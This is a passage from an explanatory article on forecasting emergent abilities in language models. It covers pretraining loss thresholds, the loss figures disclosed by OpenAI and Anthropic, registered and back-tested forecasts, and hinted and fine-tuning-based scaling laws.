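1. **Vary the prompt.** Use several wordings, and accept a correct answer in any format. Record separately how often the model follows the required format.
2. **Add solved examples.** This matters most for base models, which have had no training in following instructions.
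3. **Reveal part of the solution.** Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested a series of models that scored close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOPs. With half the words of a worked solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards scored above 7%. Such a model has some of the skills the task needs, though perhaps not all of them.
4. **Fine-tune briefly on separate questions.** Fine-tuning, which can also serve as a forecasting tool, may plant an ability as well as reveal one. Clay and colleagues raised success on their AIME problem from 3.9% to 26.6% by training on its answer. It can also do harm: fine-tuning on expert demonstrations cut the number of two-step questions that Zhai's agent could solve from 77 to 73. The tester should keep the results of the original model too.
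5. **Sample many answers.** Choose k before looking at the results, and check correct answers for lucky guesses. Run the unchanged model twice, to see how many problems switch between "unsolvable" and "solvable" by chance.

If a model fails all n attempts at a problem, its success rate with that prompt and model version is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 attempts. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer system, 1% may be far too high to ignore, because an attacker can run the model hundreds of times and will know at once when an attempt has worked.

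## Using pretraining loss as the yardstick

Some researchers plot abilities against pretraining loss instead of model size. A small model trained on a lot of text can predict as well as a large one trained on little, so two models of the same size may differ widely in what they can do. Pretraining loss reflects the number of parameters, the amount of data and the quality of the training method.

Training compute also combines parameters and data, but it doesn't reflect improvements in method. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the loss of Anthropic's models back to the first Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, according to a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes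 that better algorithms now drive so much of the progress that loss is a far better guide to ability than compute.

In 2022, Xia and others tested whether loss could replace size as a yardstick for comparing models. They compared checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and matched them by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. At the same perplexity, small and large models were improving on largely the same tokens. Perplexity also predicted few-shot scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, regardless of model size.

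### A threshold at the same loss

In 2024, Du and others looked for the loss at which particular abilities appear. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, using the same English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same architecture. They saved checkpoints throughout training and tested them on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted the scores against loss, the points from all three models fell on nearly the same curve. A 1.5-billion-parameter model late in its training scored about as well as a 32-billion-parameter model that had reached the same loss much earlier.

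Scores on eight of the benchmarks, including TriviaQA, rose steadily as the loss fell. Scores on the other four were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese.

The jumps on MMLU and C-Eval persisted under the Brier score and the probability of the correct option, and both still began at about the same loss. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't be the whole explanation. Du's team also trained 28 smaller models to completion, and these followed the same curves as the checkpoints.

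They therefore proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. In symbols, the score stays at chance while the loss L is above a threshold η, and below η it follows some function f(L) that rises as L falls. This also accounts for thresholds in size. If the loss of a fully trained model with N parameters is

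L(N) = L∞ + (c/N)ᵃ,

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no model of this kind can remove, the ability appears at

N = c · (η − L∞)^(−1/a).

The closer η is to L∞, the larger the model has to be. With a = 0.3, an ability with half the gap between η and L∞ needs ten times as many parameters. If η is below L∞, no model is large enough, and the developer has to change the data or the method.

This experiment avoids two of the weaknesses of the 2022 curves. Checkpoints fill the gaps between model sizes, and three separate training runs rose above chance at the same loss, which would be unlikely if each jump depended on the random seed. But the four benchmarks overlap, because C-Eval resembles MMLU and the Chinese mathematics problems resemble the English ones. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU also depend on elicitation, as the experiments with partly revealed solutions on GSM8K and task-relevant training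 on MMLU showed. Such training barely changes the loss on general text, so it would probably move Du's threshold. The figure of 2.2 is specific to the corpus, tokenizer and testing method used.

The definition is as loose as the one-sentence version from 2022, since neither requires a sharp rise in performance. The claim about sharpness is based on performance staying flat until pretraining loss falls to 2.2.

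### OpenAI's figures

Frontier developers had long kept their models' losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of its models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He reports them as log-perplexity, which is the same quantity, measured on a fixed set of code that OpenAI took from its own codebase and kept out of training. Pachocki argues that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding advances in AI, and that most other techniques harness the intelligence that training on this task produces.

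overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists most of the levels that Pachocki singles out. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, adds what he connects with GPT-4 and with losses below 0.8. The second column in this table converts each loss L into e⁻ᴸ, the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the next token.

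| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the next token | What Pachocki connects with it | Observed or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Observed |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4; chain-of-thought reasoning becomes productive | Observed |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics | Observed |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | Observed |
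| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities | Forecast |

The steps look small because the figures are averages per token. When loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the typical probability per token rises by only seven percentage points, but the gain multiplies over a long passage. A typical stretch of 100 tokens becomes e^(0.15 × 100), or about three million, times more probable. A modest fall in loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can write from start to finish.

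In the first four rows, OpenAI measured the loss, saw what the models could do, and connected the two afterwards. Nobody is on record as predicting that new mathematics would appear at a loss of 0.76. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made this point in a reply quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026): "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". The association between loss and ability is also looser than Du's, because Du's team tested many checkpoints on both sides of 2.2 with everything else held fixed, whereas OpenAI's models differ in data, size and later training as well as in loss. The 0.76 model might have needed all of those changes to produce new mathematics.

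### Why losses from different sources don't compare

GPT-4's loss is 0.91, and Du's models began to answer MMLU questions at a loss of 2.2. Anthropic measured a loss of 0.313 for the first Claude model, which was released in the same month as GPT-4. These losses were measured on different test texts, and probably with different tokenizers, so Claude's lower loss doesn't show that it was the better predictor.

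The tokenizer matters because the loss is an average per token. Take a text of 1,000 bytes and three models that predict it equally well, so that each has a total loss of 200 over the whole text. They differ only in how they cut it up:

| Tokenizer | Tokens in the text | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vocabulary, long tokens | 200 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Smaller vocabulary, shorter tokens | 250 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
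| Single bytes | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last model looks five times better than the first when judged by loss per token. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) raises this as an objection to comparing companies by perplexity. If the developer shares the totals, this is easily fixed by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes or characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

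Dividing by bytes doesn't make different texts comparable. Code repeats itself and follows strict rules, so it is easier to predict than a mixture of web pages in two languages. Even on one text, a model may do well because its training data contained a lot of similar material. Critics raised this about OpenAI's chart because the test consists of code and recent models train on more code than older ones. Some evidence suggests that this matters less than it might. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured 19 open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of perplexities correlated strongly, although the correlation was sometimes weaker between individual datasets.

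Comparing models by loss would require measuring each model's loss per byte on the same unseen text. Developers are less likely to train on private text by accident, but outsiders can't check it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is also small.

### The acceleration in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, the evaluation organisation METR fitted two connected straight lines to the company's pretraining losses. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, after a break in February 2026. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is about 4 to 10 times.

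OpenAI's loss has almost certainly fallen fast recently. The size of the ratio is less certain, because it depends heavily on the slow period before the break, and a straight line fits that period badly. The line's slope of 0.022 a year averages an early drop and a long standstill. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, from March 2023, then hardly moved for years. GPT-4o was at 0.904, and Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 almost three years later.

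A change of tokenizer may explain part of the standstill. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 per new token equals about 0.86 per old one. GPT-4o would then be a clear improvement on GPT-4, the earlier decline would be steeper, and the acceleration would be smaller. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubts it.

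Even a real break need not mean that research suddenly sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had solved its problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements together and draw on unused computing capacity. The writer doesn't claim this is certain, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

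Anthropic's losses fit this account fairly well. They fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 6% a year, and from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 (an unreleased model) in November 2026, or about 18% a year. OpenAI's recent rate is similar, at nearly 20%, but its earlier rate was only about 2%. Percentages can be roughly compared between the companies because a different tokenizer multiplies all of a company's losses by about the same factor. Both companies' losses began to fall faster, and OpenAI's ratio of recent to earlier rate is larger mainly because its earlier rate was lower. Each Anthropic rate is based on a single pair of models, so this is only a rough check.

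METR also plots its lines against time, so they can't show how much of the faster fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) welcomed the data but wanted to see the same plot against training FLOPs, which would help separate the two.

### The same loss and different abilities

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so the base model's loss doesn't reflect its effects, whether it adds abilities or brings out existing ones. This is Kaplan's first objection to relying on loss. The figures below, reported by 机器之心, pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The two companies' losses are on different scales.

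| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
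| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss stayed almost the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to the same pair and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would put them in the wrong order.

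Loss predicts scores better when the differences in loss are large. The models at the bottom of each company's list have much lower losses and much higher scores. They also had more reinforcement learning, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from better pretraining. Nor is the table a controlled comparison between the companies, since Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public configuration.

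By Du's definition, an ability that o3 has and GPT-4o lacks isn't emergent, because the two models have virtually the same pretraining loss. The definition works for base models trained in the same way, but for finished models it needs a second variable to account for what happened after pretraining.

Ivanov's study estimates how large that second contribution is. It covers 19 open reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fits the formula

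ECI score = b₀ + b₁ × (log-perplexity of the base model) + b₂ × (release date),

with log-perplexity adjusted for the tokenizer. The two variables account for 90% of the variance in scores. The constant b₂ is the yearly gain among models with equally good base models, and it comes to 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models of the same period gained 13.3 points a year. Dividing one by the other gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. By this estimate, open models would have improved about half as fast as they did if their perplexity had stood still.

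The estimate is useful because it quantifies a claim that had rested on examples. But release date reflects everything that changed over those 18 months, including any training on material that resembles the benchmarks, so b₂ doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the estimate also leaves out the shift from ordinary models to reasoning ones. If Anthropic's index and Epoch's have similar scales, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal more than three years of progress at Ivanov's rate. Ivanov also says the halving may not hold for closed frontier models, particularly if developers could no longer improve the base model and put all their effort into other methods.

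Loss can also rise without the model becoming less capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. More realistically, a developer could change how parameter updates shrink towards the end of training, or add another training objective. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says such changes can worsen the loss without weakening the final model.

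Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits defined by pretraining loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model.

### From a loss figure to the next ability

A developer who knows how loss falls with scale can forecast it for a planned model. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. If earlier models from the same family began to beat chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.2, and the planned one should reach 2.1, the developer can expect it to beat chance too. This works only if the corpus, tokenizer and test stay the same and some model has already crossed the threshold. If no model has shown the ability, the developer has to forecast the score from other evidence, such as partial success in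 smaller models.

Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 goes beyond any threshold observed so far. It will be possible to check it soon. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732, and at METR's recent rate of 0.156 a year, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. But "further transformative capabilities" is too vague to predict any particular capability. Frontier models have gained new abilities throughout 2026, so something is likely to fit the description whether or not that level of loss is special. A proper test would specify, before anyone trains the model, a task that models currently fail, a score that counts as success and a range of losses where the change should come.

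When a model's loss is clearly lower than that of every earlier model, there is reason to repeat all safety tests, including those that earlier models failed completely. An unchanged loss does not justify skipping them. A developer who tested GPT-4o and assumed o3 would perform about the same, because its loss was only 0.002 lower, would have missed a gain of 22 points.

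## Predicting a jump before the large model is trained

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities as ones that could not have been predicted by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. The most direct test of this claim is to publish a prediction before anyone has seen the large model's score, then compare the two. Fitting a smooth curve to known scores doesn't test the claim, however well the curve fits.

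Most forecasts in this literature are back-tests, in which the researcher fits a formula to the smaller models in a finished set and checks it against the larger ones. This is faster than waiting for a new model, but a researcher can try ten formulas and publish only the one that worked, which registering the forecast before the large model is trained would prevent.

The small models' performance also matters. If they solve 20% of the problems and the large model solves 60%, a forecaster could have extrapolated from the trend in their scores. The dispute over emergence is mostly about tasks on which all the small models score near zero or at chance.

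### GPT-4's coding forecast

The best-known registered forecast is OpenAI's. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, before training had finished. It used a power law fitted to smaller models:

−(average of ln pass rate) = a · C⁻ᵏ,

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and a and k are fitted constants. GPT-4's result fell close to the line, which spanned a factor of about 1,000 in compute. Of the later methods, only one from 2026, which gives the small models hints, has reached further on a task score.

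For its forecast, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published graph shows only the third-easiest group, which would be about 25 problems if the groups are equal in size. OpenAI describes the forecasts as very accurate for problems where it could estimate the log pass rate of several smaller models, which means problems that those models sometimes solved. If a model never solves a problem, its log pass rate is minus infinity and can't be used in the fit.

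Most people quote the ordinary average of the pass rates, not the average of their logarithms. With pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems, the ordinary average is 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to 30%. To predict the ordinary average, a forecaster also needs to know how the pass rates are spread.

The same report also shows that GPT-4 reversed a trend on Hindsight Neglect, one of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so extrapolating from them would have given the wrong prediction. So in 2023 OpenAI could forecast progress on problems of middling difficulty across a wide range of compute, but it had not shown that it could forecast an ability that the smaller models lacked.

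Schaeffer and colleagues later applied the idea to pass@k and found that the choice of k affects how predictable the score is. They fitted −ln(pass@k) as a constant plus a power of compute. Increasing compute tenfold divided the non-constant part by about 1.3 at the smallest k and about 2.4 at the largest. A steeper trend is easier to distinguish from noise, but a forecast for a large k is about whether the model will ever get a problem right, and a user may care about the first try.

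### From compute to loss to accuracy

Many forecasters split the problem in two. They first predict the large model's task loss, which is its average loss on the correct answers to the test questions, and then convert that loss into accuracy. The first stage uses a scaling law,

L(C) = E + A · C⁻ᵅ,

where E is the irreducible loss that remains however much compute the developer spends. The second stage usually uses an S-shaped curve that starts at chance.

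In 2024, Bhagia and others used this method to forecast the scores of two models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They trained a "ladder" of small models and fitted the loss using parameters and data as separate variables. On four of eight multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both models. On the other four, they were off by 6.9 points on average. Scores on those four tasks also varied considerably between neighbouring checkpoints of the same model, so no method could have forecast them exactly.

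An invented example shows where such errors come from. A test has four options per question, and a developer has trained three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. Their task losses are 1.50, 1.30 and 1.14. The loss fell by 0.20 and then by 0.16, so the second drop was 0.8 times the first. Under the scaling law this ratio stays the same, so the next two drops should be 0.128 and 0.102. For the second stage, suppose that

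accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.9))).

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.50 | 25% |
| 10²⁰ | 1.30 | 26% |
| 10²¹ | 1.14 | 31% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 0.91 | 61% |

The developer has forecast a jump from scores that barely beat chance. Now suppose that the third loss was slightly off, because of an unlucky seed or a small test set:

| Measured loss at 10²¹ | Implied irreducible loss | Forecast loss at 10²³ | Forecast accuracy |
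|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 69% |
| 1.14 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
| 1.15 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 53% |

An error of 0.01 in one measurement becomes an error of more than 0.04 in the forecast loss and about 8 points in the forecast accuracy. The error grows in the loss forecast because the developer is extrapolating a hundredfold from three models. It grows again when loss is converted to accuracy, because a loss near 0.9 is on the steep part of the curve. There, an error of 0.05 in the loss changes the accuracy by about 9 points, or 17 if the curve were twice as steep, compared with a tenth of a point at a loss of 1.5. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for the sharpest jumps. In practice developers use more than three models, which improves the loss forecast but does not reduce the error added by the steepness of the curve.

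The example also assumes that the developer knows the S-shaped curve, but the developer can't tell how steep it is or where it levels off from three models that reach only 31%. One solution is to fit the second stage to results from other people's models. Van Adrichem and colleagues explain that the developers of Delphi, an open series of models built for studying scaling, did this because all their smaller models performed at chance.

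Delphi also shows how accurate the first stage can be. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest model, which was trained with 10²³ FLOPs. The forecast used 300 times less compute. In the example above, an error of 0.2% in the loss would shift the accuracy by only about 0.3 points. But Delphi's figure is for overall pretraining loss, which is less noisy than the loss on a few hundred test answers because it is averaged over an enormous number of tokens.

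Averaging the loss over tokens can also discard useful information, because two models with the same average loss may have improved on different tokens, and only some of those matter for a given task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fitted formulas with a neural network that extrapolates from the losses on individual tokens and the accuracy so far.

### Fitting the score directly

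Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, drop the intermediate step. The team, at Apple, relates accuracy Q directly to compute by

−ln Q = A / Cᵅ.

For multiple-choice tests, the method first rescales accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. If the rescaled score Q rises from 10% to 20% with ten times the compute, −ln Q falls from 2.30 to 1.61, a factor of 0.7. Another tenfold increase in compute should multiply −ln Q by 0.7 again, raising Q to 32%, and a further tenfold increase should raise it to 46%.

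The models had up to 17 billion parameters. The formula was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested on twelve benchmarks with runs up to 6.7 times larger. Its predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 on GSM8K, the worst case. In a comparison with two-stage fits on the same models, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, and the two-stage versions had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7.

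Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage curves' worse extrapolation to compounding errors, as in the worked example. They add that it occurred even though these curves often fit the small models better. But in their own averages, the two-stage curves fit the small models less closely, so some of the gap in extrapolation may come from a poor choice of curve.

The researchers fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy to use. They warn that forecasts become reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task. For the dispute over emergence, this means the method can forecast a jump only once it has begun. The method also assumes that the trend keeps the same shape as models grow, which can fail. The same kind of formula, fitted to GPT-3's results on three-digit addition, predicted about 3% for a model that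 scored 80%.

### Borrowing other developers' models

A single developer rarely has more than a handful of models in one family, but the public has access to hundreds. Pooling them normally causes trouble because a given amount of compute buys more ability in some families than in others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, get around this by leaving compute out of the main fit:

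1. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. The second leans towards mathematics and code, and the third towards programming.
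3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that relates a model's position on these three axes to its score on a new task, using only the weaker models.
4. They used the curve to predict the scores of the stronger ones.

They tried this on four tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With dozens of models instead of five, the jumps became steep but smooth curves, and models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to predict where the scores would rise. Predictions based on compute alone were much less accurate.

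In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves and promised to check their accuracy four months later. By September they had 20 new models to test, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and they report that the curves predicted the new scores accurately. This is one of the few preregistered tests of predictions on tasks that people had called emergent.

However, they registered the relationship between scores, and Llama 3.1 can be placed on the axes only after it has been trained and run on the standard benchmarks. The result shows that Persian question-answering follows from general ability, which counts against the idea that it appears out of nowhere, but it is not a forecast made before training. A developer can turn it into one by first predicting the model's position on the main axis from compute, since within a model family that position rises steadily with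 the logarithm of compute. The forecast then has two stages again, and their errors compound.

The tasks were also getting old. For the arithmetic tasks, the team had to cut the compute limit for the fitted models to a quarter, because too many models under the original limit already scored close to perfect. A test on agents was more current, since it used clearly weaker models to predict GPT-4's score, but it checked predictions for only two models on one benchmark and one on the other.

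### When all the small models fail

If every small model within a forecaster's budget performs at chance, the forecaster has to make the task easier in a controlled way. PassUntil does this by allowing up to 100,000 attempts per question. Two other approaches are to train the small models on the task and to give them part of the answer.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine started from the observation that fine-tuning brings the jump forward, so that weaker models begin to beat chance. The more examples they used, the earlier the jump came. They plotted scores against pretraining loss, as Du's team had done to find loss thresholds, and located the elbow where each curve leaves the floor. They then fitted

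elbow = k · (ln D)ᵅ + c,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Suppose the elbow comes at a loss of 2.10 with 6,400 fine-tuning examples, 2.05 with 1,600 and 2.00 with 400. Each fourfold cut in the data lowers that loss by 0.05. Going from 400 examples to 5 takes a little over three more such cuts, so without fine-tuning the ability should appear at a loss of about 1.84.

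They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted elbow was within 0.1 of the true one on the loss scale. They then held back more of the checkpoints to measure how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, reaching the elbow took 4.3 times as much compute as the earliest successful forecast used. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is a little generous, because one forecast that used more compute than the earliest success missed by more than 0.1.

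A tolerance of 0.1 in the loss covers a wide range of model sizes. The team also made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming test on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They put the elbow 0.15 below that model's loss and converted this to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in the loss would correspond to roughly a doubling of the model's size or more. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because LLaMA 2 has no model that large and Meta's later models belong to other families.

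Even so, Snell and colleagues forecast where scores would start to rise from the floor, using models that were still on it or within 3 points of it. They forecast only that point, not how high scores go afterwards. They acknowledge that their forecasts extend to only 4 times the compute, far less than the 1,000 times OpenAI managed for abilities that had already begun to improve. They also don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning may speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or it may bring out an ability the small model already had.

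Van Adrichem and colleagues reach much further by giving hints. They run the test at many hint levels, from no help to a complete worked solution, and fit one S-shaped surface to all the scores:

accuracy = lo + (hi − lo) · σ(β₁ · log₁₀ C + β₂ · H + β₃),

where H is the hint level, σ is the standard S-shaped function, and lo and hi are the lowest and highest scores on the curve. A separate floor keeps the forecast flat below the point where the ability appears. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real test.

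The forecaster assumes that showing a model each additional part of the solution raises its score as much as multiplying its compute by a fixed factor. Suppose revealing another tenth of the solution raises the score as much as doubling compute. A small model that scores 30% when shown half the solution should then need five doublings, or 32 times its compute, to score 30% unaided. The forecaster can measure this factor on small models because their scores with hints are well above zero.

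On GSM8K, a law fitted to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted the 10²³-FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to 10²² FLOPs. Even when the fitted models used at least 5,600 times less compute than the target, the hinted forecast was off by less than 7 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary method predicted nearly 100% on a mathematics competition where the 32-billion-parameter model scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

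This is the most impressive result for a score that starts at the floor, but it was a back-test on finished models. These Delphi forecasts also used the most demanding kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. That method needs a suitable stronger model with the same vocabulary. The simpler hints, which hide random words of the solution or cut off its end, erred in opposite directions when extended beyond about tenfold, so much of their accuracy came from averaging the two. Repeated training runs also reduced the error. The average over nine Delphi forecasts was 3.3 points with up to three seeds at each size, compared with 10.2 points with the original single runs.

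### How many tasks are predictable at all

Researchers tend to demonstrate their forecasting methods on tasks where those methods could work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu and Cho, examines how common such tasks are. They reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported that performance follows from pretraining loss. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, improved smoothly, as the standard formula assumes. The other 28 got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify.

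The result can also depend on seemingly minor details, such as which text researchers use to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on web pages, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. When they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On CoQA, a reading test, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection looked better. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction with scale in one team's experiments but followed a clean scaling law in another's, where the questions had more answer options.

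More tasks may be predictable than the 39% figure suggests. A task with an S-shaped curve counts as a failure because the standard formula becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, but Ruan's and van Adrichem's teams designed their methods for S-shaped curves. Some tasks may also look less predictable than they are. BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too close together, but it did show one in a set with a wider range. The figure is better read as a reason to check that a task has been following a scaling law before extending that law.

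*Small-Scale Experiments*, which Lourie and Cho wrote with two colleagues at Meta, gives more reason for hope about the first stage. It finds that pretraining loss follows a scaling law even in models with 4 million parameters, provided the researcher tunes training settings, such as the learning rate, far more thoroughly than is usual. No law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, but it was recognisable with 64 and accurate with 256. Small models need more tuning because fewer combinations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is still practical, since one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million.

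Extrapolation remains the weak point. The team estimated the same law several times, each time from a separate sample of 128 runs at four sizes. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged farther from it because each implied a different irreducible loss, as in the worked example. The paper therefore recommends small experiments for choosing between designs, but urges caution in using them to predict values far beyond the data. It also uses loss as a proxy for ability, which works only while the training data stay the same.

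### Abilities that nobody has written a test for

Every method so far starts from a set of questions with known answers. The hinted laws also need a worked solution to each question. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect that as models improve, it will get harder to build tests of this kind that models haven't already mastered. Even with perfect forecasts for 50 benchmarks, a developer would learn nothing directly about an ability that none of them measures.

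In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used weak models' scores to predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help strong ones on GSM8K. The benefits of the technique were well known by then. A forecaster in 2020 would have had no chain-of-thought scores to fit.

Verbal forecasts can cover abilities that have no benchmark, but they are hard to score. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* reviews ten such predictions made in January 2026. One was that AI would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new AI proofs, the author at first thought this prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous. A numerical forecast in the same set, about the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, already looked clearly too low by early March.

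A developer that anticipates a danger can write a test for it early, check that small models improve on the test in some regular way, and publish a forecast with a range. The first evidence of an unanticipated danger will come from the large model itself, unless changes inside the network give an earlier sign. Testers can still find that evidence before release if they start with the checkpoints saved during training and spend part of their time on things that no benchmark covers.

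## Looking inside the network for a sudden change

A jump in a benchmark score can come from the model or from the rule for marking its answers. A network's parameters and internal signals don't depend on any marking rule. If a new mechanism forms inside the network over a short stretch of training, just as a score rises, the marking rule can't be the whole explanation. If the mechanism starts to form before the score moves, watching for such mechanisms might also warn developers of abilities that no benchmark covers.

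Most of the evidence comes from following one network through training, since researchers can compare its checkpoints part by part. The jumps reported in 2022, however, were differences between finished models of different sizes. If an ability appears suddenly during training in models of every size, that doesn't explain why a large model can do something that a small one can't.

### Induction heads

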